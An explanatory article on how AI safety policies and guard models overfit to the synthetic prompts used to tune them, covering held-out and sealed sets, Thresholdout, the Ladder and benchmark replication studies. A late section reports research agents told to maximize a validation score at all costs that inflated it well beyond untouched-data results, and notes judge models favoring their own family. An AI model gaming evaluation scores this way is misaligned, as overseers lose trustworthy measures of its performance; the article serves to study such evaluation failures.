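# Overfitting safety policies to the synthetic data used to tune them

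## How a safety policy and its test set come to be built together

An AI safety policy is a set of rules on what an AI system may do or allow. One rule might bar a chatbot from explaining how to make a weapon, and another might specify which insults a forum's filter should remove. To measure how well a system follows these rules, a team runs it on test prompts and counts how often its behavior complies with the policy. Often a language model writes those prompts, and the team revises the policy until the score rises.

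The risk in this practice is overfitting. In machine learning, a model overfits when it learns accidental features of its training examples and then does worse on new ones. People who write rules can do the same by hand. If they keep each revision because it scored well on the same 200 prompts, some of the gain may be limited to those prompts. Finding out whether such gains carry over to new prompts and real users requires testing, with attention to where the scores come from.

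### One rule, followed through the loop

Suppose a company runs a homework chatbot for teenagers and wants a rule to stop it from helping with dangerous online challenges. OpenAI's *Helping developers build safer AI experiences for teens* (2026) announced a set of such rules, covering dangerous challenges among other topics, for developers to adapt and revise.

The team's first draft is one sentence: flag any message that asks how to do a dangerous challenge. A language model then writes 200 messages, half that break the rule and half that only come close, and labels each one "flag" or "allow". These messages and labels are synthetic data, a term for prompts, conversations or labels generated by a language model rather than collected from users. To score the rule, the team gives it to a guard model, a classifier that flags prompts or responses that break a safety policy. The guard model's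 output matches the label on 164 of the 200 messages, or 82%.

Somebody then reads the 36 errors. About half are harmless messages that the guard flagged. In one, a student asks why doctors warn against a certain challenge, and in another, someone wants to know what to do for a friend who fainted. The team adds a sentence to the rule exempting questions about risks, news and first aid. Most of the other errors are messages that describe a stunt without calling it a challenge, so the team adds a sentence to cover those too. The score rises to 179 out of 200, or 89.5%. Among the remaining 21 errors, the team finds six where the guard seems right and the label wrong, and it changes those labels. The score is now 185, or 92.5%, although neither the rule nor the guard has changed since the last count. The team goes through a few more rounds, in which it also throws out some confusing messages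 and has the model write replacements, and the score reaches 190, or 95%.

Each step is reasonable, and some of the labels probably were wrong. But the team checked labels only where they differed from the guard's output, so it never reviewed cases where both were wrong. Corrections made this way can only raise the score.

Lee and Kahng (2025), in *Data-Prompt Co-Evolution*, recommend a loop much like this one. One practitioner they interviewed described three developers who tried roughly 100 queries in sessions of an hour or two and settled on a system prompt if the results looked good. Lee and Kahng regard the strict separation of test data from instructions as a leftover from when model training was slow, and their tool lets developers revise the two together. This is a good way to find out what a rule should say. Measuring the finished rule also requires data from outside the loop, and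 Lee and Kahng held out 20 real posts for each of their two moderation tasks.

### What tuning changes

In the homework example, the policy is text that a model reads at run time. Palla, Redondo García and colleagues (2025) named this arrangement in *Policy-as-Prompt*. According to *It is not enough to give your moderation rules to ChatGPT* (2026), its appeal is that a team can edit a sentence instead of retraining a model. Tuning here means changing the wording, which is fast. Lee and Kahng's tool could rescore 50 examples in 3.4 seconds with 20 requests running in parallel, so a team can look at dozens of scores in an afternoon.

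A model's decisions can also be sensitive to a policy's wording and formatting. Palla and colleagues cite findings that replacing paragraphs with bullet points, or changing capitalization, can shift a model's results, and *Case as Judge* (2026) notes that minor rewording can alter decisions on unchanged content. So when a revision gains two points, part of the gain may come from the new sentence's meaning and part from borderline verdicts that happened to change for the better on these prompts. Test cases can also end up in the policy itself. In Lee and Kahng's user study, 9 of 16 participants put concrete examples into their instructions when they used the tool, compared with 2 of 16 without it.

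A guard model can instead learn a policy indirectly, from thousands of examples that people have labeled according to its rules. OpenAI notes in *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) that "the classifier never actually sees the safety policy". Tuning changes the training examples, their labels, the threshold above which a message is flagged and, through retraining, the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output. This is slower, and when a rule changes, the old labels may no longer fit. Palla and colleagues say relabeling them is often impractical. But OpenAI observed that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good labels can outperform gpt-oss-safeguard, its own model for applying written policies. These classifiers can also overfit in their own way. Markov, Zhang and colleagues, who built a moderation classifier at OpenAI, warn in *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content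 Detection in the Real World* (2022) that a model trained on lopsided data can start flagging anything of the form "X is hateful".

Finally, a company can train the assistant to decline or answer carefully without a separate filter. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) describes this approach for conversations about psychosis, suicide and emotional dependence. OpenAI wrote detailed guides to good and bad responses, then used the same guides to teach the model and to track its performance. Tuning here changes the training conversations, the grading of answers and the assistant's weights. Because the assistant uses those weights for all its answers, a change meant for one subject can affect others.

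### Why the prompts are synthetic

Harmful requests are rare. Markov and colleagues found self-harm in 0.04% of the user prompts they sampled and hateful threats in 0.017%. At the self-harm rate, a team would have to read about 250,000 random prompts to collect 100 examples. OpenAI estimates that 0.01% of ChatGPT messages show possible signs of psychosis or mania, so collecting 100 examples of those would mean reading about a million messages.

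Privacy is another reason to generate prompts. Ilin, Matevosyan and colleagues (2025), who trained a small guard model at Apple, cite it in *Lightweight Safety Guardrails via Synthetic Data and RL-guided Adversarial Training*, along with coverage of risks and ease of adaptation. Synthetic data also helps when a rule is too new to have past examples. Tavakkol, Chen and colleagues (2025) at Google report in *SYNAPSE-G* that many of the abuse policies their system had to enforce came with little or no labeled data, so a language model wrote the first examples and the system then searched for real content that resembled them.

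Generated prompts reflect the way they were generated. To get its first self-harm examples, OpenAI's moderation team filled in a template that specified the narrator, when the act happened, the type of text, a word that had to appear, and how many spelling errors to allow. The template adds variety only in the ways its writers thought of. Ilin and colleagues warn that synthetic data may lack the complexity and noise of real data.

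### Tuning set, held-out set, sealed set

The 200 messages in the homework example are a tuning set, meaning examples whose scores or errors guide revisions. Many papers call this a validation or development set. A held-out set contains examples that nobody used in training or revision, though the team may have seen its score more than once. A sealed set is a held-out set that the team scores only once, after freezing the policy. *PolicyGuard* (2026), which covers a written policy that screens prompts to coding assistants, describes editing and rescoring the policy until two rounds in a row bring less than 1% improvement, then locking the policy file and evaluating once on the sealed data.

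These labels describe how people have used the data, so they can change. If the homework team scores its sealed set, dislikes the result, reads the errors and edits the rule, that set becomes a second tuning set and the team no longer has a sealed one. Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, suggest that new safety benchmarks include a small split for quick experiments, while the full set remains the standard for headline claims. They acknowledge that if readers start to accept results from the small split, researchers will have little reason to run the full set.

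### Splitting the gap

Suppose the homework team runs the same generator again with the same instructions, and the frozen rule scores 90% on the new messages. The team then collects real messages from its users and has them labeled, and the rule scores 78% on those. The 90% score divides the gap between the tuning score and the score in use into two parts.

(tuning set − real prompts) = (tuning set − fresh synthetic prompts) + (fresh synthetic prompts − real prompts)

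95 − 78 = (95 − 90) + (90 − 78), or 17 = 5 + 12

The 5 points reflect adaptive overfitting, in which a score overstates true performance because earlier results on the same data guided later choices. The 12 points reflect distribution shift, which here means that the test inputs differ in kind from production traffic, the conversations real users have with a deployed system.

A sealed set from the same generator would have caught the 5 points, and a larger tuning set or fewer rounds of revision would probably have shrunk them. None of these measures would reveal or reduce the 12 points, because even a carefully guarded synthetic set contains the same generator's imitation of how a teenager writes. Only messages from outside the generator can expose the shift, and reducing it requires tuning on material closer to real traffic. Text written by people isn't necessarily close enough. Markov and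 colleagues found that models trained on public datasets did poorly on OpenAI's production traffic, where inputs were usually much longer.

The shift part can also be negative, because a generator told to write hard cases may produce messages more difficult than anything users send. With scores of 95, 90 and 95, the adaptive part would still be 5 points, but the overall gap would be zero because the real messages are easier.

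Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) divided the gap this way in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, for which they built new test sets for two image-recognition benchmarks. They included a third term for sampling error, and noted that for a single model it is unclear how to separate adaptation from shift. They drew new images from the same sources and repeated the original selection process, but that could only approximate the original mix of images. A team with a prompt generator is in a better position because it can draw new prompts at any time, though it has to repeat the whole procedure. If people removed odd messages from the first batch before tuning began, they should clean the new batch by the same standard.

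Common safety test sets contain 100 to 500 harmful prompts, according to Beyer and colleagues, and sampling error matters at these sizes. With 200 fresh messages, a score of 90% has a margin of about 4 points either way, and two independent batches could differ by 5 points by chance. The adaptive part in the example is therefore barely distinguishable from noise. With 2,000 fresh messages, which take little compute to generate, the margin falls to a little over 1 point.

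Real messages are harder to get, and the share of them that break the rule matters as much as their number. Half of the tuning set breaks the rule. If only 0.04% of real messages do, a guard that never flags anything is 99.96% accurate. A guard that catches 95% of violations and wrongly flags 5% of harmless messages (its false-positive rate) is 95% accurate on both the tuning set and real messages. But in a million real messages, it catches 380 of the 400 violations and also flags 49,980 harmless messages, so more than 99% of its flags are wrong. The 78% in the example is comparable with the other two scores only if the real test set is also half violations. Otherwise the team should compare the catch rate and the false-positive rate separately.

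Published results often lack the middle score, the one on fresh conversations of the same kind as the test set. After OpenAI's update on mental-health conversations, an automated test rated 92% of responses as compliant, up from 27% for the previous GPT-5 model, or 89% fewer bad responses. OpenAI estimated 65% fewer in production traffic. Clinicians counted 39% fewer, but they compared the update with GPT-4o, an older model. The automated test used conversations selected for difficulty, so distribution shift may explain some of the gap between 89% and 65%. Without the middle score, readers can't tell how much of the gap comes from adaptive overfitting.

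### Who writes the labels

All of these scores depend on the labels being correct, and a mistake common to every set of labels doesn't show up in the differences between scores. Suppose outside reviewers find that 8% of the labels on the real messages are wrong. The guard's true accuracy on that set could then be anywhere from 70% to 86%. If the guard and the labeler are the same language model, the lower end is more likely, because they tend to make the same mistakes and each shared mistake counts as a success.

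*Open-Domain Safety Policy Construction* (2026) presents a system in which a language model drafts even the moderation policy, using a one-sentence definition and web searches. One model could then write the rule, the test messages and the labels, and also enforce the rule. High agreement between its decisions and the labels would show that the model applies its own rule consistently, but it would be weak evidence that the rule catches what the company is worried about.

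There is evidence that related models favor each other. In *Preference Leakage*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) trained small models on text from GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 or Llama 3.3, then had the same three models judge their answers. In most pairings, the judge favored the small model trained on the judge's own text. The effect nearly vanished between GPT-4o and Llama 3.3, and the experiment concerned general answer quality, not safety labels.

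Rewriting the rule may not help much if the labeler's verdicts depend little on the rule it is given. *Adversarial Pragmatics for AI Safety Evaluation* (Reynolds, 2026) cites a benchmark by Alloula and colleagues that gave language-model judges altered definitions of safety. The judges changed 5% of their verdicts on average, but applying the new definitions faithfully would have changed more than 15%. In the homework case, the guard and the labeler might agree on 95% of messages even though the first-aid exemption has very little effect on the verdicts of either.

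Using a different model as the labeler breaks the link, but *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) finds that language models do not share one definition of safety. It also warns that raw agreement looks high whenever one label dominates. Reynolds ran into this problem with an 18-item benchmark, and discloses having written both the items and the reference labels. An automated judge matched those labels 67% to 98% of the time, depending on the category, but these rates were mostly about what it would have scored by always giving the most common answer. It did not match Reynolds's label on any of the cases marked as risky.

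The remedy for labeling error is to use labelers who did not write the rule and cannot see the guard's verdicts. These labelers will still disagree on some cases. The clinicians who rated ChatGPT's responses for OpenAI agreed with one another 71% to 77% of the time. If a guard matches a single labeler 95% of the time on similar material, it has mostly learned that labeler's interpretation.

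## Reusing a test set and the reusable holdout

In the homework example, 5 of the 17 points between the tuning score and the score on real messages came from adaptive overfitting. A team can produce a gap of that size just by trying many versions of a rule and keeping the one with the highest score, even if nobody reads the errors.

### How picking the best score inflates it

Suppose a rule's true accuracy is 80%, meaning that it would get 80% right on an endless supply of prompts from the same generator. On any particular 200 prompts, its score will differ from 80% by chance. The standard error, which is the typical size of that difference, is

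√(0.8 × 0.2 / 200) ≈ 0.028, or 2.8 points.

Now the team tries 50 edits, none of which changes the true accuracy. If the 50 scores were independent, the highest would average about 2.25 standard errors above 80%, or a little over 6 points, so the team's best score would be about 86%. The inflation grows slowly with the number of edits (about 4 points for 10 edits and 9 points for 1,000) and is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of prompts. With 2,000 prompts, the best of 50 edits would score only about 2 points too high.

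Real edits aren't independent, because two versions of a rule give the same verdict on most prompts. Suppose every version gets the same 150 prompts right and the same 30 wrong, and the verdicts on the other 20 flip at random with each edit. The expected score is still 80%, but only those 20 prompts can separate one version from another. The best of 50 edits will get about 15 of them right instead of 10, for a score of 82.5%, so the inflation falls from 6 points to 2.5. The errors that all versions share may still make the whole set look too hard or too easy, but they can't add to the inflation from choosing the best version. *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (Bertran, Roth and Wu, 2026) lists this kind of similarity among the proposed reasons why reused machine learning benchmarks mislead less than theory allows.

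### Questions fixed in advance and questions that depend on earlier answers

So far the team could have written all 50 edits before seeing any score, and statisticians know how to correct for selection in that case. *Algorithmic Stability for Adaptive Data Analysis* (Bassily, Nissim and colleagues, 2015) gives log(k)/α² as the order of the number of examples needed to keep k scores within α of their true values. Because of the logarithm, going from 50 edits to 5,000 only roughly doubles the number of examples needed.

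In practice, edit 20 depends on how edits 1 to 19 scored, so the formula no longer applies. Adaptive data analysis is the study of this situation. In *The Ladder*, Blum and Hardt (2015) describe an attack that could be applied to guard models. Suppose 400 guards flag at random on 200 prompts, half of which break the rule. Every guard has a true accuracy of 50%, but the luckiest will score about 60%. Now suppose we add an adaptive step, discarding every guard that scored 50% or less and letting the rest vote on each prompt. The majority vote will score about 79% on the same prompts because it combines the remaining guards' slight luck on them, but it will score 50% on new prompts.

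A team can do a milder version of this without intending to, by keeping every sentence that seemed to raise the score and combining them all in one policy.

Bassily and colleagues show how much adaptivity increases the number of examples needed in the worst case. If the team sees exact scores, it needs on the order of k/α² examples instead of log(k)/α². That is no better than collecting a new sample for every question. If an algorithm adds suitable noise to the scores, the requirement drops to about √k/α², ignoring logarithmic factors. For 10,000 questions, log(k) is about 9, √k is 100 and k is 10,000, so noise avoids much of the increase but not all of it.

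### Thresholdout, step by step

In *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) turned this result into a practical tool called the reusable holdout, a held-out set that a team can query many times, but only through an algorithm that limits what it returns. Their main version of the algorithm is Thresholdout.

The team has two sets of prompts from the same source. It may do anything it likes with the first, which Dwork and colleagues call the training set and which here is the tuning set. It never sees the second, the holdout. Before starting, it also chooses a threshold (say 4 points), a noise level σ and a budget (say 10). Each query then runs like this:

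1. The team submits a rule, and the algorithm scores it on both sets.
2. The algorithm adds random noise to the threshold and checks whether the gap between the two scores exceeds it.
3. If the gap is smaller, the algorithm returns the tuning score, which the team already had. The budget stays where it is.
4. If the gap is larger, the algorithm returns the holdout score plus some noise, takes one unit off the budget and draws new noise for the threshold.
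5. Once the budget reaches zero, the algorithm stops answering.

If a rule scores 92% on the tuning set and 90% on the holdout, the reusable holdout would usually return 92%. If the scores are 95% and 88%, it might return 88.7%, leaving a budget of 9.

All the noise comes from the Laplace distribution, a symmetric curve with a sharp peak and long tails. Its scale is σ for a returned score, 2σ for the threshold and 4σ for the extra noise added to each comparison. The comparison is therefore much noisier than the score.

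When the two scores agree, as they usually do, the team learns only that they agree, which reveals very little about the individual prompts in the holdout. Dwork and colleagues show that the number of queries can grow exponentially with the size of the holdout, provided that the number of overfit rules grows more slowly than the square of that size. A team can therefore keep using the holdout for a long time if its revisions rarely overfit, but it will soon exhaust its budget if they constantly do. Dwork and colleagues also describe a one-sided variant that uses up the budget only when the tuning score is the higher of the two. That would suit a policy team, which has little reason to worry about a rule that does better on the holdout.

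### Why differential privacy limits overfitting

The noise makes Thresholdout differentially private. Computer scientists developed differential privacy so that an agency could publish statistics about people without exposing anyone's record. A procedure is differentially private, with parameter ε, if replacing any one record (here, a test prompt) changes the probability of every possible output by a factor of at most e^ε. When ε is 0.05, that factor is about 1.05.

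A thought experiment explains the link to overfitting. If somebody had replaced one holdout prompt with a new prompt from the same source before any work began, Thresholdout's answers would have had nearly the same probabilities. So would the team's final rule, because the holdout influences the rule only through those answers. But in this imagined run, the original prompt had no influence on the rule. The rule must therefore do about as well on a prompt that was in the holdout as on one that wasn't. This holds for every prompt in the set, so the expected holdout score must be close to the expected score on new prompts. With ε at 0.05, a rule with a true accuracy of 80% could score at most 84% on the holdout, on average.

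A bound on the average error still allows large errors in an unlucky run. Bassily and colleagues proved that, with high probability, the errors stay small for all the questions in a sequence at once.

The privacy guarantee weakens with each answer. If each answer has parameter ε, then m answers together have a parameter of at most mε, or roughly √m × ε by a more careful argument when ε is small. The budget caps this total, and the √k in the sample size comes from the more careful argument.

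### A test on data with no signal

Dwork and colleagues tested Thresholdout on 10,000 training examples and 10,000 holdout examples, each with 10,000 random attributes and a label chosen by coin toss. Because the attributes are unrelated to the labels, no classifier can have a true accuracy above 50% on such data.

Their simulated analyst followed a common procedure. It kept only the attributes that correlated with the label in the same direction in both the training set and the holdout, with both correlations above a minimum size. It then combined the strongest of these into a simple classifier in which each attribute counts for or against the label. With 500 attributes, the classifier scored over 63% on both the training set and the holdout, but no better than chance on a fresh sample.

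The cause is the same as in the voting example. A typical attribute that passed the holdout check would by itself predict about 50.6% of the holdout labels by luck, and combining 500 such attributes raises that to 63%. The analyst had used the holdout only to confirm findings from the training set, which many people would regard as good practice. Dwork and colleagues point out that cross-validation, which rotates the part of the data used as the test set, would not have helped.

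When the analyst could access the holdout only through Thresholdout, overfitting essentially disappeared. The reported accuracy was a valid estimate of the true 50%, though it could be off by up to the threshold of 4 points. In a second experiment, 20 of the attributes had a weak but real connection to the label, and the analyst still found a good classifier. This matters because an algorithm could trivially avoid overfitting by revealing nothing.

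The experiment is weaker evidence for the formal guarantee, because Dwork and colleagues used less noise than their proof requires and drew it from a different distribution. It succeeded with settings that they found to work on this problem.

### Reporting less: the Ladder and the Generic Holdout

Blum and Hardt designed the Ladder for machine learning competitions, where hundreds of contestants submit entries and watch a public leaderboard. The Ladder stores a contestant's best score so far. If a new entry beats that score by a set margin, the Ladder reports the new score, rounded to a multiple of the margin. Otherwise it repeats the old one. With a margin of 2 points and a best score of 82%, the Ladder reports 82% for an entry that scores 83%, and 86% for an entry that scores 86%.

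With this margin, the reported score can rise at most about 50 times, however many entries a contestant submits, and every other answer is a repeat. The complete record of answers can therefore be written as a short list of the entries that improved the score and the score each time. Only a limited number of such lists are possible, and each leads to one sequence of entries. The analyst can treat the entries in all these sequences as questions fixed in advance and apply the ordinary correction to them. Blum and Hardt prove that the error of the best reported score grows at most like the cube root of log(kn)/n, for k entries and n examples. With exact scores, it can grow like the square root of k/n.

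Choosing the margin is awkward, so Blum and Hardt also give a version that sets it automatically. This version requires a new entry to beat the old best by one standard error, computed from the examples on which the two differ. If a revised rule differs from the best one on 20 of 200 prompts, the required gain is about 2.2 percentage points, so the revised rule must get at least five more of those prompts right than the old one does. Blum and Hardt call this significance test heuristic because it does not correct for the number of entries.

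They ran the voting attack against this version, using 4,000 hidden labels. Under the scoring method of Kaggle, a company that hosts such competitions, the reported score quickly drifted from the true score, while the Ladder's bias stayed small. They also replayed 1,785 real entries from a Kaggle contest on photo quality, and the Ladder produced almost the same ranking as Kaggle had. That contest had little overfitting to begin with, so the replay mainly shows that the Ladder doesn't harm an ordinary competition.

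*The Generic Holdout* (Nakkiran and Błasiok, 2018) describes a method that returns only "true" or "false". A policy team could ask, "Does this revision beat the current policy by at least 2 points on the holdout?" and would get an answer but no score. The method suits a team that wants to find one or a few real improvements and then stop. Thresholdout uses up some of its budget on each overfit rule, so a team whose ideas mostly fail can use it up quickly. The Generic Holdout allows many failures and instead limits the number of successes. To estimate the size of a confirmed gain, the team can keep a second small set.

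Each failure reveals little, but allowing many of them still requires a stricter test. Suppose a team may submit up to 100 revisions and will stop after three have passed. Because each revision can depend on earlier results, the process could lead to 166,750 different tests. To keep the chance of any false pass below 5%, each test has to be strict enough to allow for all of them. A single test fixed in advance would require a gain of about 1.6 standard errors, while each of these requires about 5, roughly three times as much.

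### How many questions a holdout can answer

An earlier paper by Dwork's group, *Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis* (2014), proved that a sample of n examples can in principle support almost exponentially many adaptive questions. The method that achieves this takes too long to run on realistic data. For methods that run in a reasonable time, the known limit is about n² questions.

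*Interactive Fingerprinting Codes and the Hardness of Preventing False Discovery* (Steinke and Ullman, 2014) showed that this limit can hardly be improved. Under a standard cryptographic assumption, no efficient method can accurately answer more than about n² adaptive questions. When each example has on the order of n² attributes, the limit holds even for methods with unlimited computing power. The proof constructs an analyst who already knows the true distribution and asks questions that gradually reveal which examples are in the sample. The analyst can then ask a question on which that sample is misleading.

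No policy team behaves like this, and a limit of n² would still allow 90,000 questions for 300 prompts. The limit also applies only to methods that must answer every question accurately. The Ladder avoids it by giving no estimate for entries that fail to improve. With a small holdout, the size of the errors becomes a problem long before a team reaches the n² limit.

### A policy team with 300 or 10,000 held-out prompts

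Suppose the homework team plans 50 revisions and wants every answer from Thresholdout to be within 5 points of the truth, with 95% confidence. With a budget of 10, the main theorem in Dwork and colleagues requires about 51 million held-out prompts, and with a budget of 1 it still requires 5 million. The theorem's constants are very conservative, and Dwork and colleagues did not intend them for direct use.

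A more lenient calculation uses only the privacy part of the argument. To keep each rule's holdout score within about 5 points of its true accuracy, ε should be 0.05. For Thresholdout, ε equals 2B/(σn), where B is the budget and n is the number of held-out prompts. Solving for σ gives the noise that the team would have to add:

| Held-out prompts | Budget | Noise in a returned score | Noise in the threshold comparison |
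|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1 | 19 points | 84 points |
| 300 | 10 | 189 points | 843 points |
| 10,000 | 1 | 0.6 points | 2.5 points |
| 10,000 | 10 | 5.7 points | 25 points |
| 1,000,000 | 10 | 0.06 points | 0.25 points |

The figures are standard deviations. Suppose the latest revision raised accuracy by 2 points. With 300 prompts, the answers would be meaningless. With 10,000 prompts and a budget of 10, a returned score would typically be off by almost three times the gain, and the comparison would be so noisy that the algorithm would use up its budget on gaps that don't exist. With a budget of 1, the returned score would be precise enough, but the comparison noise would still be larger than the gain.

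A million prompts would solve the problem, and a team with a generator might be able to produce that many. But that team could also test each of 100 revisions on its own fresh set of 10,000 prompts. Each score would then have a standard error of 0.4 points, and the team wouldn't need Thresholdout.

The team could instead copy the looser settings from the no-signal experiment, with a threshold of 4 points and little noise. With 200 tuning prompts and 300 held-out prompts, the two scores typically differ by 3.7 points by chance. Most of that gap is the same for every version of the rule, because one set happens to be harder than the other. In an unlucky draw, almost every revision would exceed the threshold, and the budget would run out after about ten. If both sets have 10,000 prompts, the typical chance gap is only 0.6 points and the settings become workable. Even then, a false gain of 2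 points would go undetected because it is below the threshold.

Rogers, Srebro and colleagues (2020), in *Guaranteed Validity for Empirical Approaches to Adaptive Data Analysis*, found that this difficulty is general. The guarantees have to hold even against an analyst who is trying to overfit, and at practical sample sizes they often fail to beat splitting the data and using a new piece for each question. Rogers and colleagues also found that the worst errors they could provoke from Thresholdout with 5,000 examples were much smaller than the errors that theory permits, so it probably works better than its proven guarantees suggest.

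Their own method, Guess and Check, takes advantage of this. The analyst supplies an estimate and a margin of error, from any source, and the algorithm checks both against a holdout. It returns the guess unchanged if it passes and makes later checks stricter if it fails. In their simulations, where most questions did not depend on earlier answers, the method began to beat data splitting at about 2,000 examples. The team with 300 prompts cannot use any of these methods as a substitute for more data.

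### Uses in AI evaluation in 2025 and 2026

Few AI evaluations have used the reusable holdout so far. The examples below are all from 2026, and none tests a safety policy. They concern agents that train models or modify themselves, where the same statistical problem arises faster.

Bertran and colleagues gave research agents running on Claude a one-bit version of the Ladder. After each attempt to train a better model, the agent learned only whether it had beaten its previous best. On all eight datasets, these agents did as well as or slightly better than agents that saw the full score. This is encouraging for policy teams because it suggests that much of a score's precision may be useless for deciding what to try next.

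The one-bit record also makes it possible to bound the error in the reported accuracy. With 5,000 validation examples, 50 attempts and at most seven improvements, the reported accuracy is within 2.4 points of the truth at the first improvement and within 4.7 points at the seventh, with 95% confidence overall. The same formula gives margins of 1.7 and 3.3 points for a team with 10,000 prompts, and 10 and 19 points for a team with 300.

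*Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?* (Sun, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) presents REUSE, a system for agents that repeatedly propose changes to themselves. The agent may study its development data freely, but all it learns from the evaluation set is which change, if any, REUSE has adopted. REUSE adopts a change only if the change passes a significance test that accounts for every possible sequence of earlier decisions.

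Sun and colleagues had a small language model propose up to eight changes to a classifier in each of 200 rounds, and they repeated the run 30 times. When they always adopted the change with the largest positive gain on 2,000 evaluation examples, 75 of the adopted changes, nearly 20%, brought no improvement on a separate set of 50,000 examples. REUSE adopted no such changes, and its final classifiers improved by 7.02 points, compared with 7.04 for the simple method. A standard correction for the number of tests also avoided false adoptions, but it was so strict that the classifiers improved by only 2.35 points.

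The simple method helped nearly as much in the end, and its final score on the reused set was only 0.43 points too high. False adoptions mostly just wasted steps. In a safety policy they could do more harm, since each one might leave an exemption in the text that there is no reason to keep.

Sun and colleagues also give a formula for the smallest gain that REUSE can reliably detect. Suppose the homework team tests one revision at a time and each revision changes whether the rule is right on 10% of prompts. With 10,000 held-out prompts, the first revision would need a true gain of about 1 point. By round 50, after three adoptions, a revision would need about 2.2 points. With 300 prompts, the first would need almost 6 points and the one in round 50 nearly 13, but a revision that affects 10% of prompts can gain at most 10. Yes-or-no answers therefore make a holdout of 10,000 useful for detecting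 gains of a few points, which Thresholdout with a budget of 10 did not, but a holdout of 300 is still too small to detect such gains reliably.

Other approaches avoid reuse altogether. *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) requires a fresh audit sample for each proposed update, collected after the update is frozen. *Which Leakage Types Matter?* (2026) describes a rule that allows only one assessment per evaluation set, and treats it as the limiting case of the reusable holdout, with no reuse allowed. This rule is equivalent to the sealed set and is easier to enforce than a noise budget.

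### What the guarantee covers

These guarantees apply only to new examples from the same source as the holdout. If a language model wrote the held-out prompts, the guarantee covers further prompts from that model with the same instructions. In the homework example, a reusable holdout could therefore have dealt with the 5 points of adaptive overfitting, but not the 12 points of distribution shift. If the labels are systematically wrong, the guarantee applies to agreement with the wrong labels.

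The theory also assumes that the examples are independent draws, which synthetic prompts may not be. If a generator writes 10,000 prompts by rewording 100 scenarios, a rule that happens to suit one scenario will do well on about 100 prompts. The set may then carry little more information than 100 independent prompts, and the margins calculated above would be far too narrow.

Another assumption is that the team learns about the holdout only through the algorithm. Reading the errors violates this assumption. Bertran and colleagues did the equivalent when they gave their agents the validation examples and told them to maximize the score at all costs. At 38 of 102 checkpoints, the validation result was more than 10% better than the result on untouched data. A language model that edits the policy might also have seen the test prompts during its own training, and adding noise to the answers would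 not hide prompts it had already seen.

If a team builds the holdout from real messages, the guarantee applies to users like those who wrote them. But real violations are so rare that the team may find only a few hundred, and with 300 prompts the noise was larger than any realistic gain.

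## What fresh copies of old benchmarks showed

Studies that compared scores on old benchmarks with scores on fresh data mostly found very little overfitting, even though machine learning researchers had reused some of the test sets for a decade without adding noise or limiting the number of queries. The worst-case bounds from the theory of test-set reuse allow for enormous overfitting under those conditions, and the theory offers little reassurance to a team with 300 held-out prompts.

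### Rebuilding CIFAR-10 and ImageNet

Recht and colleagues built new test sets for two image-recognition benchmarks, CIFAR-10, which has small pictures in 10 classes, and ImageNet, which has photographs in 1,000. The new CIFAR-10 set had 2,000 images, drawn from the same larger collection as the original and matched to its keywords within each class. Two graduate students on the team labeled the images, following the original instructions.

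For ImageNet, Recht and colleagues searched the photo site Flickr for pictures uploaded around the same time as those in the old set. Crowd workers looked at grids of 48 pictures and selected those that showed a given class. At least ten workers saw each picture, and the share who selected it is called its selection frequency. The researchers then chose 10,000 new pictures whose selection frequencies matched those of the old set.

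Every model did worse on the new images. Accuracy fell by 3 to 15 points on CIFAR-10 and by roughly 11 to 14 points on ImageNet, where the best model went from 82.9% to 72.2%. But the rankings hardly changed, and better models lost less. On CIFAR-10, the new scores followed a line:

new accuracy = 1.69 × old accuracy − 72.7

Two models that scored 90% and 95% on the old set would therefore score about 79% and 88% on the new one, so a 5-point lead would grow to more than 8 points. The slope for ImageNet was 1.11.

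Adaptive overfitting should have shrunk the newer models' lead on the fresh images, because those models came after more rounds of tuning on the original test images. The lead grew instead, so Recht and colleagues mainly blamed distribution shift, saying the new images were slightly harder.

They also gave a simple model of how harder images could produce such a line. Each image has a difficulty, drawn from a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ, and each classifier has a skill s. The classifier's accuracy is

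Φ((s − μ) / √(σ² + 1)),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. A harder test set has a larger μ, which lowers every score but keeps the order. If the value inside Φ falls by 0.45 for both classifiers, scores of 95% and 90% become 88% and 80%, almost exactly what the CIFAR-10 line gives. A change in difficulty alone can therefore account for both the drop and the growing lead.

Accuracy depended heavily on which images were chosen. Recht and colleagues drew three ImageNet samples from the same pool of Flickr pictures and removed wrongly labeled images from all three. Average accuracy was 12 points lower than on the old test set for the sample with matched selection frequencies, and 2 points higher for the sample with the most frequently selected pictures.

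The matching was also flawed, because ten workers give only a noisy estimate of selection frequency, as Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020) point out in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*. The Flickr pool probably had a larger share of unclear pictures than ImageNet, so a Flickr picture with a high measured frequency was more likely to be an unclear one that scored high by chance. When Engstrom and colleagues showed each picture to 40 workers, the average selection frequency was 85.2% for the old set and 80.7% for the new one. Correcting for this bias left only 3.6 points of an 11.7-point accuracy drop unexplained. A policy team could make the same mistake if it used a few labelers' votes to match real messages to its synthetic prompts by clarity.

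The remaining 3.6 points could include some adaptive overfitting. Recht and colleagues say they could not rule out overfitting that caused a drop of roughly the same size for every model, which would leave the rankings intact. Detecting it would take a second test set drawn at random from the same data as the first.

### Public and private scores on Kaggle

Kaggle competitions randomly split their test data into a public part, whose score contestants see after each submission, and a private part, whose score stays hidden until the end. A random split avoids distribution shift between the two parts, so a systematic gap between their scores suggests adaptive overfitting.

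*A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues, 2019) compared public and private scores in 120 classification competitions, each with at least 1,000 submissions. In most of the 34 competitions scored by accuracy, the average gap was within 2 points, and public scores were about as likely to be lower than private scores as higher. The most popular one had 35,247 submissions and still showed no sign of substantial overfitting.

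The top 10% of submissions, which contestants had probably adapted most to the public data, showed more evidence of overfitting. In a contest on predicting insurance purchases, public scores in this group were about 1 point too high. Statistical tests also found more large gaps than chance would produce, though in big test sets even a tiny gap can be statistically significant.

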